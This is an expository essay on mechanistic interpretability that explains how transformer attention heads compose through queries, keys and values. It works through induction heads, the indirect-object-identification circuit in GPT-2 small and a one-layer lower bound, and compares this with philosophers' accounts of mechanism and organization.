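# Composition between attention heads as the organization of transformer circuits

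## Attention heads, the residual stream and what a mechanism is

Nearly all large language models use transformers, neural networks containing small units called attention heads that move information from one position in a text to another. Transformers stack heads in layers, so a head in a later layer can take as input something that a head in an earlier layer produced. Researchers then say that the two heads compose. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked out the algebra of these links in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* and used it to explain how small models continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text.

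This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it. According to the overview *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), the strongest evidence for this approach comes from fairly narrow cases, two of which appear throughout the literature. One is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. The other is indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In both cases, researchers identify several heads and trace how one feeds into another.

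"Mechanism" is also a technical term in the philosophy of science. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier philosophers in holding that interpretability researchers seek mechanistic explanations in the philosophers' sense. If this is right, the researchers face a fairly demanding standard, because such an explanation has to describe how the parts are organized as well as what they are. Whether links between heads can supply that organization depends on how each field defines its terms.

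### The transformer as a running sum

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 in the models that Elhage and colleagues studied. "Ralph" with a space in front is one token, while "Ralph" without the space splits into "R" and "alph". For every token in the vocabulary, the model computes a score, called a logit, for how well that token would continue the text. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities.

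An embedding matrix, $W_E$, converts each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Many models add a second vector that encodes the token's position. The model then keeps one running vector for each position, and these vectors make up the residual stream. Every layer has two halves, an attention layer with several heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Each half computes a result from the current vectors and adds it to them.

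Researchers say that a head or an MLP layer reads from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream by a matrix, and writes to the stream when it adds a vector to it.

Because every step is an addition, the final vector at the last position $n$ is a plain sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. With slightly simplified notation it is

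$$x_n^{\text{final}} = x_n^{0} + \sum_{l,h} \text{head}^{\,l,h}_n + \sum_{l} \text{MLP}^{\,l}_n ,$$

where $x_n^0$ is the embedding, $l$ runs over layers and $h$ over the heads in a layer. An unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns this vector into logits. Multiplication by a matrix distributes over a sum, so the logits also split into separate contributions, one from each head, one from each MLP layer and one from the original token. A researcher can therefore ask how much a given head adds directly to the logit for "Mary".

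That direct share can be a poor measure of the head's importance. The vector the head writes stays in the stream, where every later layer can read it, so the head can also affect the output by changing what later heads do. A head could add almost nothing directly to the logit for "Mary" and still be necessary for the answer.

A later layer can read what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, but it doesn't necessarily use it. A single head works with only a small part of the stream, often 64 or 128 dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues point out that two heads can easily use separate parts and never affect each other. The architecture permits a connection between any earlier head and any later one, but which connections matter depends on training and has to be found empirically.

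Normalization complicates this sum. Real models normalize the vector before each layer and again before the unembedding. They subtract its mean, divide by its standard deviation, then apply a learned scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues leave this step out of their equations. Ferrando and colleagues note that one can fold it into the neighbouring matrices if one treats the standard deviation as a constant, though it actually changes with the input. One can still decompose the vector into contributions, but their sizes depend on a scale that differs from text to text.

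The MLP layer needs less explanation here. It transforms the vector at each position separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x),$$

where $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on each number by itself. Since no position enters into the calculation for another, all movement of information between positions falls to the attention heads. This is one reason why so much of the literature is about heads. Another is less flattering. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers from their small models partly because they had had "much less success" in understanding them, and they call the omission a major weakness of their work.

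### One attention head, step by step

At a given position $i$, a head performs five operations.

1. **Query.** It multiplies the vector at the current position by a matrix $W_Q$, which gives a much shorter vector, $q_i = W_Q x_i$.
2. **Key.** It multiplies the vector at each position $j$, up to and including $i$, by a second matrix, which gives $k_j = W_K x_j$. Later positions play no part, because the model has to predict them.
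3. **Softmax.** It takes the dot product of the query with every key, divides by the square root of their length, $\sqrt{d_h}$, and applies softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 become weights of roughly 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. These weights, $a_{ij}$, are the attention pattern.
4. **Value.** It multiplies the vector at each position by a third matrix, $v_j = W_V x_j$, and averages the results according to the weights.
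5. **Output.** It multiplies that average by a fourth matrix, $W_O$, which restores the full length, and adds the product to the residual stream at position $i$.

Four matrices per head is the way programmers store the thing. Elhage and colleagues observed that the four only ever act in pairs. The score between two positions is $x_i^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, x_j$, in which the query and key matrices appear only as a product, and the vector that travels from $j$ to $i$ is $W_O W_V\, x_j$ times the attention weight. So two matrices describe the head completely:

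$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K , \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V .$$

The first product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends, and the second, the OV circuit, determines what it writes when it attends there. (Ferrando and colleagues use row vectors, so their equations have the factors in the opposite order.) Both products are large square matrices, but they have low rank because everything in them passes through the head's 64 or 128 dimensions. Most directions in the residual stream therefore have no effect on them. This form is useful for analysis, but running a model in it would be much too slow.

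A thought experiment from the same paper shows how separate the two circuits are. An attention-only model runs once on a text, and every attention pattern is recorded. The model then runs again with those patterns held fixed. Normalization aside, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens, because the model's only nonlinearity is in computing the attention patterns.

The separation also causes errors in one-layer models. Suppose a head raises the probability of "mind" in "keep … in mind" and of "bay" in "keep … at bay". From either "in" or "at", it attends back to "keep", and its OV circuit converts "keep" into higher logits for both "mind" and "bay". Because what the head writes depends only on the source token, it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors of this kind in the weights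 of one-layer models. A single head can relate the current token to an earlier one and the earlier one to a prediction, but it cannot relate all three freely.

Adding more heads to the same layer does not remove the limit, because heads in one layer work in parallel. Each takes the same residual stream as input, none receives the others' outputs, and their outputs are added together. The usual presentation of a transformer obscures this because it stacks the results of all the heads into one long vector and multiplies that by one large output matrix. Splitting the matrix into one block per head shows that the product equals the sum of the heads' separate outputs. Elhage and colleagues therefore describe a one-layer attention-only model as an ensemble, in which one component predicts the next token from the current one and the heads contribute patterns like the "keep" example.

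In a two-layer model, the second layer's heads read a residual stream that contains the outputs of the first layer's heads. Those outputs can enter a later head's queries, keys or values, with quite different effects. Elhage and colleagues call this composition and identify it as the key difference between one-layer and two-layer attention-only models. They remark that without it, the second layer would only add more heads like those in a one-layer model.

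### Circuits and ablation

An explanation of one behaviour rarely needs the whole network. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 heads, completes indirect object identification (IOI) sentences. They treated the model as a computational graph whose nodes are the terms of the calculation, such as heads and embeddings, and whose edges are the interactions between those terms. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An older, finer-grained definition used features, which are meaningful directions in the model's vector space, as the nodes instead of whole components.

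Wang and colleagues' circuit for IOI contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. Researchers check a claim like this with ablation, which means removing a component's contribution and seeing what changes. They have to replace the component's output with some value, because later components still take it as input. Zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and preferred mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference texts. This removes information that varies across those texts, such as which name a head is copying, but keeps information that is constant, such as the fact that the head is copying a name.

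The choice of reference texts matters because every IOI sentence repeats one name. An average over IOI sentences would preserve the information that a name repeats, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with the same grammar and three unrelated names. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) describes two more variants: resample ablation, which inserts the component's output on a different input, and optimal ablation, which inserts a constant trained for the purpose. The paper evaluates each circuit together with its ablation setting. This seems right, because "the model works without this head" means little unless we know what replaced the head's output.

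Definitions of a circuit differ in how they treat the connections between components, which matters for composition. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) defines a circuit as a set of components and a set of connections, and counts it as faithful if the behaviour survives the ablation of every node and edge outside it. Wang and colleagues instead describe their circuit as an induced subgraph, which includes all the edges between the chosen nodes. Their whole-circuit test likewise knocks out the nodes outside the circuit and lets the rest run. Such a test can show that 26 heads suffice for most of the behaviour, but not which connections among them contribute to it. Wang and colleagues needed separate experiments on particular paths to show that.

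The behaviour also depends on components other than the 26 heads. The experiments on the heads left the MLP layers intact, and when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLP layers after the first, GPT-2 small could no longer do the task.

### Mechanisms in the philosophers' sense

Biologists and neuroscientists explain things by describing how they work, and seldom by deriving them from laws of nature, as an older theory of explanation required. The logical empiricists developed that theory in the middle decades of the twentieth century. The philosophers who call themselves new mechanists started from laboratory practice instead, and set out to say what a description of how something works has to contain. *Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) gives the best-known answer, defining mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of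 regular changes" between a starting condition and a finishing one.

Their first example is the signal that passes from one nerve cell to the next. The phenomenon to explain is that activity in the first cell changes the voltage of the second. The parts are the two cells, the neurotransmitter molecules and the receptors. The activities are what these parts do. The first cell releases the molecules, they diffuse across the gap and bind to receptors, and the binding depolarizes the second cell. The organization is how the parts and activities are arranged in space and time. The cells have to be close enough for the molecules to diffuse from one to the other, the molecule and the receptor need matching structures and charges, and release has to come before binding.

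This case shows why organization is a separate item. If the second cell were moved a centimetre away, every part would still be present and able to do everything it could do before, but no signal would arrive.

Machamer and colleagues insist just as strongly on activities. On their view, penicillin cures pneumonia by doing something, not merely by being present. They represent a mechanism as a chain, A→B→C, in which the arrows stand for activities. A missing arrow leaves a gap in the explanation even when A, B and C are all correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives the jigsaw puzzle as an example of something that has parts in a definite arrangement but is not a mechanism, because nothing happens in it.

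Philosophers proposed more definitions over the following decade, and many have since settled on one with deliberately few requirements, which they call minimal mechanism. Under this definition, a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts "whose activities and interactions are organized so as to be responsible for the phenomenon". It doesn't require regularity, so it allows mechanisms that work only once, and it doesn't require the whole to serve a function. It also drops the requirement in some earlier accounts that one can alter any part without disturbing how the others work. Dropping that requirement matters for neural networks, where other components may well respond when one is ablated. Wang and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 small that take over copying names only after the heads that normally do it are ablated.

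Organization remained after this trimming because it distinguishes mechanisms from aggregates. In an aggregate, the relevant property of the whole is a simple sum of the properties of its parts, like the weight of a heap of sand. In a mechanism, the parts interact and together do something that none of them can do alone. The sum of head outputs in a one-layer model looks much like an aggregate. How far the comparison holds depends on stricter tests that mechanists have proposed for organization.

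Mechanisms can also contain other mechanisms. The opening of a sodium channel is one step in the depolarization of a nerve cell, which is one step in the transmission of a signal, and each step has its own mechanism. Every field stops at parts it accepts as basic for its purposes, and researchers who write about circuits of heads have treated heads as those parts. Williams and colleagues warn that heads, like neurons, often don't match any single functional role, and they see no reason to expect a single correct way to divide up a network.

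### Two senses of "composition"

The two fields also share the word "composition", but they mean different things by it. Work on transformers uses it in the mathematical sense, where composing two functions makes the output of one an input to the other. The relation runs from an earlier head to a later one, and it can be strong, weak or absent.

Philosophers use "composition" for the relation between parts and the whole they make up, which doesn't require one part to provide input to another. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition* describes the issue as when two or more objects compose a further one, for instance whether four wooden legs and a flat surface, once attached, make a sixth object.

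In any transformer, heads can compose something in the philosophers' sense, by being its parts, without composing with each other in the interpretability researchers' sense, which requires one head to read another's output. For example, the 12 heads in the first layer of GPT-2 small together make up an attention layer, but none of them reads another's output. When somebody writes that certain heads "compose the IOI circuit", they may mean only that the heads are its parts.

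### What a list of heads leaves open

Wang and colleagues sort their 26 heads into seven classes, each named for what it does. Name Mover Heads attend to a name and copy it to the output. S-Inhibition Heads attend to the second "John" and write a signal that steers attention away from that name. These labels describe parts and activities, but the model's answer also depends on how the classes are connected. The model answers "Mary" rather than "John" because the inhibition signal enters the queries of the Name Mover Heads and lowers their attention to "John". A list of where each head attends and which vector it writes would omit this connection.

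In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that after researchers identify the causal roles of a mechanism's components, they must still find the dependencies among those roles. They illustrate this step with an experiment on mice. While a mouse prepares a movement, neurons in a region at the front of the motor cortex are active in both hemispheres. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two might hold redundant copies, or each might depend on the other. All three hypotheses involve the same parts with the same activity, so listing the active neurons could not distinguish between them. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity recovered soon after the silencing ended. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. Hu and colleagues conclude that the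 hemispheres are partly redundant modules, coupled so that one can restore the other.

For a transformer, the natural candidate for a mechanism's organization is which earlier head feeds which later head, and whether it does so through the queries, the keys or the values. A list of heads identifies only the mechanism's parts. Do the links between them describe how it is organized?

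## Theory: how one head's output reaches a later head

The possible links between heads follow from the arithmetic of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues derive them by path expansion, in which they write the model as a product with one factor per layer and multiply it out into a sum with one term for each route through the model. The smallest model in which this produces anything new has two attention layers and no MLP layers. Most of the models in their paper have 12 heads per layer, so the term counts here use 12. The equations omit normalization, biases and the factor $\sqrt{d_h}$ for readability, since these don't affect the argument.

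### Routes to the logits

Let $x^0_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, and let $A^a_{jk}$ be the weight that a first-layer head $a$ gives to position $k$ when it works at position $j$. After the first layer, the stream at position $j$ holds

$$x^1_j = x^0_j + \sum_{a}\sum_{k} A^{a}_{jk}\, W^{a}_{OV}\, x^0_k .$$

The second layer does the same thing again, except that its heads, $b$, start from $x^1$:

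$$x^2_i = x^1_i + \sum_{b}\sum_{j} A^{b}_{ij}\, W^{b}_{OV}\, x^1_j .$$

Substituting the first equation into the second and multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ gives the logits at position $i$:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{logits}_i ={}& W_U\, x^0_i \\
&+ \sum_{h}\sum_{j} A^{h}_{ij}\; W_U W^{h}_{OV}\, x^0_j \\
&+ \sum_{a,b}\sum_{k} (A^{b}A^{a})_{ik}\; W_U W^{b}_{OV} W^{a}_{OV}\, x^0_k .
\end{aligned}$$

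The first line is the direct path, in which the current token's embedding reaches the output without passing through any head. It can only express which tokens tend to follow the current one, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The second line has one term for every head $h$ in either layer, and each term has the same form as in a one-layer model. In the third line, head $a$ carries information from position $k$ to an intermediate position $j$, and head $b$ then carries it from $j$ to $i$. Summing over all possible $j$ multiplies the two attention patterns as matrices, which gives the product $A^bA^a$.

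With 12 heads in each of the two layers, there is one direct term, 24 single-head terms and 144 two-head terms. Elhage and colleagues credit an earlier derivation of the same structure to Dong and colleagues, who had studied what attention networks can express.

This expansion is exact if we treat the attention patterns as fixed. But the model computes the second layer's patterns from a residual stream that the first layer has already changed. An expansion of the logits alone leaves out this dependence.

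### Routes to an attention score

A second-layer head $b$ decides how much to attend from position $i$ to position $j$ by computing a score,

$$s_{ij} = (x^1_i)^{\top}\, W^{b}_{QK}\, x^1_j .$$

The vector $x^1_i$ on the left produces the query, and $x^1_j$ on the right produces the key. Each of them is a sum of 13 vectors, namely the embedding and the outputs of the 12 first-layer heads at that position. Write $o^a_i$ for the output of head $a$ at position $i$. Multiplying out the two sums gives

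$$\begin{aligned}
s_{ij} ={}& (x^0_i)^{\top} W^{b}_{QK}\, x^0_j
+ \sum_{a} (o^a_i)^{\top} W^{b}_{QK}\, x^0_j \\
&+ \sum_{a} (x^0_i)^{\top} W^{b}_{QK}\, o^a_j
+ \sum_{a,a'} (o^a_i)^{\top} W^{b}_{QK}\, o^{a'}_j ,
\end{aligned}$$

which has 13 × 13 = 169 terms.

| Source of the query | Source of the key | Terms | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | Embedding | 1 | None |
| First-layer head | Embedding | 12 | Q |
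| Embedding | First-layer head | 12 | K |
| First-layer head | First-layer head | 144 | Q and K together |

A first-layer head has only the term in the top row. The other terms let a second-layer head attend in ways that no first-layer head can.

An earlier head's output can enter a later head's queries (Q-composition), keys (K-composition) or values (V-composition). V-composition produces the two-head terms in the logits. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) gives the same definitions in terms of matrices. A head Q-composes with an earlier one if its matrix $W_Q$ reads from a subspace that the earlier head affects, and likewise for K-composition with $W_K$ and V-composition with $W_V$. One pair of heads can compose in all three ways at once.

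### Why V-composition makes a new head and the others don't

The two-head terms have the same form as the single-head terms. Where a single head has a pattern $A^h$ and a matrix $W^h_{OV}$, a V-composed pair has

$$A^{b\circ a} = A^{b}A^{a}, \qquad W^{b\circ a}_{OV} = W^{b}_{OV}\,W^{a}_{OV}.$$

The product $A^bA^a$ is itself a proper attention pattern, because its entries are nonnegative, each row sums to one, and it gives no weight to later positions. If head $b$ gives weight 0.9 to position 3, and head $a$ at position 3 gives weight 0.8 to position 2, then this route contributes 0.72 to the pair's weight on position 2. Elhage and colleagues therefore call the pair a virtual attention head. It has no query and key matrices of its own, since its pattern comes from the patterns of the two real heads, but otherwise it works like an extra head.

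Virtual heads can be useful. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that attends two tokens back. Elhage and colleagues often saw previous-token heads but did not see real heads that attend two tokens back, and they suggest that virtual heads may already do this. Similarly, a head that finds the subject of a clause could combine with one that finds the previous clause. Virtual heads are also numerous, because the number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers, while the number of real heads grows linearly.

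Elhage and colleagues devised a way to check whether a trained model relies on virtual heads, building on their thought experiment with fixed attention patterns. In the first run with the patterns fixed, they save every head's output but add zero to the stream in its place, so that only the direct path reaches the logits. In the next run they add the saved outputs, which brings in only the single-head terms. One more run brings in the virtual heads. The difference in the model's prediction error between successive runs measures what each group of terms contributes. Virtual heads contributed little in the two-layer model they examined, but Elhage and colleagues speculate that larger models may depend on them more.

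Q- and K-composition can't be rewritten this way. The earlier head's output goes into the later head's attention scores, which pass through softmax before the later head moves anything, and softmax doesn't distribute over a sum. Suppose a head can attend to two positions with equal scores, so each gets a weight of 0.5. If an earlier head adds 2 to the first score, that position's weight rises to 0.88. If a second earlier head adds another 2, the weight rises to 0.98, so the same contribution now changes it by 0.10 instead of 0.38. If an earlier head adds 2 to both scores, the weights don't change. Each earlier head's effect on the pattern depends on what all the others have contributed, so we can't assign it its own pattern and OV matrix and add the result to the logits.

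The same problem arises in *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which expands the output of a two-layer model by layer and gets ten terms. Two bypass the second layer. The other eight arise because the second layer's queries, keys and values can each come from the embedding or from the first layer. The paper notes that the expansion is not strictly correct, because softmax doesn't act on each term separately, but defends it as a reasonable approximation. Elhage and colleagues avoid the problem by expanding the attention scores, where the sum is exact, and applying softmax afterwards.

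*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes Q- and K-composition as changing how attention routes information, and V-composition as changing only the information transferred. A researcher can therefore treat a V-composition link as another part, a virtual head, and list it with the real heads, but a Q- or K-composition link has no equivalent description as a head.

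### An induction head on four tokens

After reading the sequence A B C A, a model that continues repeated patterns should predict B, because B followed the earlier A. Two heads can produce this prediction through K-composition.

In a simple example, we divide the residual stream at each position into two separate subspaces, called slots. The first slot holds the token at that position, and the second starts empty. Head 1, a previous-token head in the first layer, attends from each position to the one before it and copies the token there into the current position's second slot. Position 1 has no earlier token, so we assume the head writes nothing there.

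Head 2, in the second layer, is at position 4. It forms its query from the first slot, which holds A, and its keys from the second slot, so it compares A with the token before each position. In this example, a match scores 5 and everything else scores 0.

| Position | Token (first slot) | Predecessor (second slot) | Score from position 4 | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | empty | 0 | 0.007 |
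| 2 | B | A | 5 | 0.980 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.007 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.007 |

The weight on position 2 is

$$\frac{e^{5}}{e^{5}+3} = \frac{148.4}{151.4} \approx 0.98 .$$

Head 2 then takes its values from the first slot, so it copies B from position 2. Its output is 98% B, and the model predicts B.

Without head 1, the second slot is empty everywhere. All four scores are 0, so the attention to B falls to 0.25. Head 2's weights are unchanged, but it now copies a mixture that is half A, a quarter B and a quarter C, because A occupies two of the four positions.

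If head 2 formed its keys from the first slot, the query A would match positions 1 and 4, each with a weight of about 0.50, and the head would copy A. To copy B instead, it needs a key at B's position that contains B's predecessor. When each key comes from the preceding token, a query for the current token matches the position just after that token's earlier occurrence. Elhage and colleagues describe these shifted keys as the central trick of induction heads.

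Only one of the 169 terms in the expansion of the scores contributes to induction. It has the embedding on the query side and head 1's output on the key side, and the matrix between them is $W^{2}_{QK}W^{1}_{OV}$. This product must act as a matching matrix, giving a high score when the two tokens are the same and a low score otherwise. Head 2's OV circuit must act as a copying matrix, so that attention to B raises the logit for B.

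Suppose the unembedding ignores the second slot. In the logit expansion for the same model, head 1's single-head term is then zero. Its virtual-head term with head 2 is also zero, because head 2 takes its values only from the first slot and so $W^{2}_{OV}W^{1}_{OV} = 0$. The prediction still depends completely on head 1, but only through the number 0.98, which is held fixed in the expansion.

The example simplifies by having head 1 write nothing at position 1, where no earlier token exists. A real head's attention weights must sum to one, and position 1 can attend only to itself. Head 1 would therefore copy A into A's own second slot, head 2 would find two matches, and the attention to B would drop to about 0.50. In the models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a special token at the start of every text prevents this by giving the first ordinary token a predecessor. The induction heads in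 these models also attend to the start token when they find no match.

*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* tests a similar hand-built circuit numerically. The input is a sequence of six random vectors of 768 numbers, repeated three times. The first head has an exact previous-token pattern, and an identity matrix does the matching. The resulting attention pattern resembles that of an induction head in a trained model, with each position attending to whatever followed the same vector earlier. The paper adds that in a full model this is only one term among many, so the weights also have to suppress the others, and real induction heads will probably be messier.

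Elhage and colleagues report that other two-layer models develop a head that attends a little further back than the previous token. Presumably this lets those models also use one of the 144 terms in which heads supply both sides of the score. If the query contains the token before the current one, and the key contains the token two places before the candidate, the later head can match a second token of context. An induction head that combined this with the basic match would attend more strongly to a place where the last two tokens both match than to one where only the last token does.

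### The same prediction by Q-composition

*Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (Li, Benna and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to build an induction head without K-composition. The first-layer head is a duplicate-token head. It attends from the final A, at position 4, to the earlier A at position 1, and copies the earlier token's position into the residual stream at position 4. The second-layer head uses this information as its query, attends to the next position, 2, and copies B.

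Both versions use two heads to predict B after A B C A. In the first, the earlier head works at B's position and affects the later head's keys. In the second, the earlier head works at the final A and affects the later head's queries. The description "a first-layer head feeds an induction head" fits both versions.

The Q-composition version needs position information in the residual stream. GPT-2 puts it there by adding a position vector to every embedding, but the small models of Elhage and colleagues add it only when they compute queries and keys. A first-layer head in those models has no position vector to copy, so they can't use this version directly.

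### What one attention layer cannot do efficiently

These constructions show that two layers are enough for induction, but they don't rule out a single layer solving the problem by an unknown method. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be very large to do so.

They define the task exactly. The model receives $n$ tokens. At each position, it must output the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a special symbol if the current token hasn't occurred before. Take any one-layer transformer with $h$ heads, an embedding of $m$ dimensions and $p$ bits of precision. If it solves this task on all sequences of $n$ tokens from an alphabet of only three symbols, then

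$$hmp = \Omega(n),$$

which means that for long texts the product of the three quantities must grow at least in proportion to the length.

The theorem covers a broad class of one-layer transformers. Queries, keys and values can be any functions of a position and its vector, whereas a real head can only multiply by a matrix. The final step can be any function of the vector at that position, so adding an MLP after the attention layer wouldn't help. The two restrictions are that each position's initial vector depends only on its own token and its place in the sequence, and that rounding the model's numbers to $p$ bits doesn't change any of its outputs.

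The proof treats the transformer as a way of sending messages. In the standard INDEX problem, Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a number between 1 and $k$. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his number, and Bob must name the bit at that place in her string. Bob can't always be right if the message is shorter than $k$ bits, because two different strings would produce the same message, and he would give the same answer for both even where they differ.

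Sanford and colleagues combine the two inputs into one sequence. Alice's bits go in the even positions. Bob puts a question mark just before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and a final question mark ends the sequence. If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is

$$0\;\;1\;\;?\;\;0\;\;0\;\;1\;\;?$$

The last question mark has one earlier occurrence, which is followed by the token 0, Alice's second bit. A transformer that solves the induction task therefore gives Bob his answer.

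Suppose the transformer has one layer. The query at the last position depends only on the final question mark, which both players know. Alice can therefore compute each head's unnormalized attention weights on her own positions and the weighted average of the values at those positions. For each head, she sends Bob that average, which is $m$ numbers, and the logarithm of the total weight. Bob computes the same quantities for his positions, combines the two averages in proportion to their total weights, and applies the model's output function. Alice has sent at most $Chmp$ bits, for some constant $C$, and Bob can recover any one of the $k$ bits. So $Chmp$ must be at least $k = (n-1)/2$.

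The argument fails for two layers because heads in different layers can compose. A previous-token head in the first layer would write Bob's symbols into the vectors at Alice's positions. The second layer's keys at those positions would then depend on where Bob had put his question mark, so Alice couldn't summarize her half of the sequence in advance.

For two layers, Sanford and colleagues cite constructions in which the number of heads and the embedding dimension stay constant and the precision grows only logarithmically with $n$, provided the alphabet has at most $n$ symbols. The gap between the two cases is therefore exponential. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two layers with one head each, and no MLP layers, suffice for the basic task. In its construction, the first layer chooses where to attend using only relative positions, and the second uses only content similarity,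 as in the A B C A example. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) extends the two-layer result to induction heads that match any fixed number of preceding tokens.

Later papers have used both the bound and its proof. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of constructions for particular tasks, cites the bound alongside a similar limit on recognizing correctly nested brackets. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) adapts the reduction from INDEX to show that a one-layer model needs a size proportional to the number of edges if it must read a list of a graph's edges and follow the only edge leading out of a given node. The original bound assumes limited precision, but *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points to newer work that uses a different method to prove limits on one-layer transformers with infinite precision.

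The theorem is less informative about models of realistic size. A single layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and a stream of 768 numbers. At 16 bits of precision, $hmp$ is 147,456, while GPT-2 reads at most 1,024 tokens. The inequality holds easily, so it doesn't exclude a one-layer solution at that length. The theorem also concerns models that are right on every possible sequence, including ones that almost never occur in ordinary text. Whether training finds induction in one layer or two has to be tested by experiment.

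The task requires B's position to have information about its predecessor before the match. The theorem does not establish that another attention head must supply this information. If each position's initial vector already contained the previous token as well as its own, head 2 from the example could complete the task in a single layer. But in a standard transformer only attention moves information between positions, so an earlier head has to supply it. The bound is the same whether the later head receives the information it needs through its keys or its queries.

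### From possible links to a circuit

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads. There are 66 ways to choose an earlier and a later layer, and each choice allows 12 × 12 = 144 pairs of heads, for a total of 9,504 pairs. Each pair can be linked through queries, keys or values, so the model has 28,512 possible links between heads.

This count covers only single steps from one head to another, and there are many more complete routes. In an attention-only model of the same depth, the logit expansion would have $13^{12}$ terms, or about 23 trillion, because a route can go through any one of the 12 heads or none in each of the 12 layers. GPT-2 small also has MLP layers, and a head's output can pass through one of them on its way to a later head. The expansion can't be extended exactly to those routes because of the activation function inside each MLP layer.

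*An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* notes that expansions of this kind are useful only if a relatively small number of terms account for most of the result. It suggests this could be the case because each head uses a small part of the stream, so heads can avoid each other's parts. But it also notes that the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small, with 64 dimensions each, can together fill all 768 dimensions of the stream. Unless their contributions are small, some heads in the next layer must read part of what they wrote.

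Overlap is therefore a matter of degree. A head that reads from 64 dimensions chosen at random would pick up, on average, one twelfth of the squared length of any vector in the stream. Almost all of the 28,512 links will therefore have nonzero strength, even if training never made use of them. To separate the strong links from the rest, researchers compute composition scores from the weights and compare them with those of random matrices.

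Even a strong link in the weights may have no effect on a particular text. If the two-head model from the example is given A B C D instead of A B C A, head 1 still writes each token's predecessor into the second slot, and head 2 still forms its keys from that slot. But no token has D as its predecessor, so every score is 0 and head 2 spreads its attention evenly, just as it does on A B C A when head 1 is missing. The weights are the same for both texts, and so is every term in the algebra. A circuit is specific to a particular behaviour, and the expansion contains no information about which behaviour is being studied.

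## Conceptual argument: what mechanists ask of organization

The algebra of composition is the same for every text and every set of weights, so we can't use it to determine whether a trained model's heads are organized in the mechanists' sense. Philosophers have proposed several tests for this kind of organization. William Wimsatt (1997) distinguished organized systems from mere sums, and James Woodward (2002) asked whether one can change the parts independently. Carl Craver (2007) described kinds of organization and a way to identify the relevant parts. Arnon Levy and William Bechtel (2013) argued that a pattern of connections can sometimes explain a behaviour with few details about the parts. All four works predate the transformer, which was introduced in 2017, so applying their tests to attention heads is a new step, and other readings of the same tests are possible.

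### Is the output a sum of the heads?

A property of a whole is aggregative, relative to a particular division of that whole into parts, if it meets all four of Wimsatt's conditions.

1. Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for similar ones, does not change it.
2. Adding or removing parts changes only its amount.
3. Dividing the parts into groups and recombining them does not change it.
4. The parts do not help or hinder one another in producing it.

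The weight of a heap of sand meets all four conditions, but the heap's stability fails the first because it depends on how the grains are arranged.

For a transformer, let the property be the logit for "Mary" and the parts be the heads. Once the model has run on a text, each head's direct contribution to that logit is a number, and these numbers add up. We can add them in any order and group them by layer or by function, and leaving one out only changes the total. So they meet the first three conditions, but normalization prevents them from fully meeting the fourth, which makes them close to an aggregate but not quite one. Suppose two heads contribute 3 and 1. If a third head writes a large vector that has nothing to do with "Mary" but doubles the standard deviation of the stream, the final normalization cuts the two contributions to 1.5 and 0.5.

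This holds only for outputs that the heads have already produced. Leaving a head out of the sum isn't the same as removing it from the model, because later heads might have produced different outputs without it. In a one-layer attention-only model, the two have the same effect, apart from normalization, since no head takes another's output as input. Such a model is close to an aggregate of its heads, but in a deeper model only the final addition of their outputs is aggregative.

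The two heads that completed A B C A with B show the difference. If we put head 2 in the first layer and head 1 in the second, with the same weights, the second slot is still empty when head 2 reads it. Head 2 then spreads its attention evenly and gives B a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.98. Head 1 still copies each token's predecessor, but too late for head 2 to use it. The pair therefore fails the first condition.

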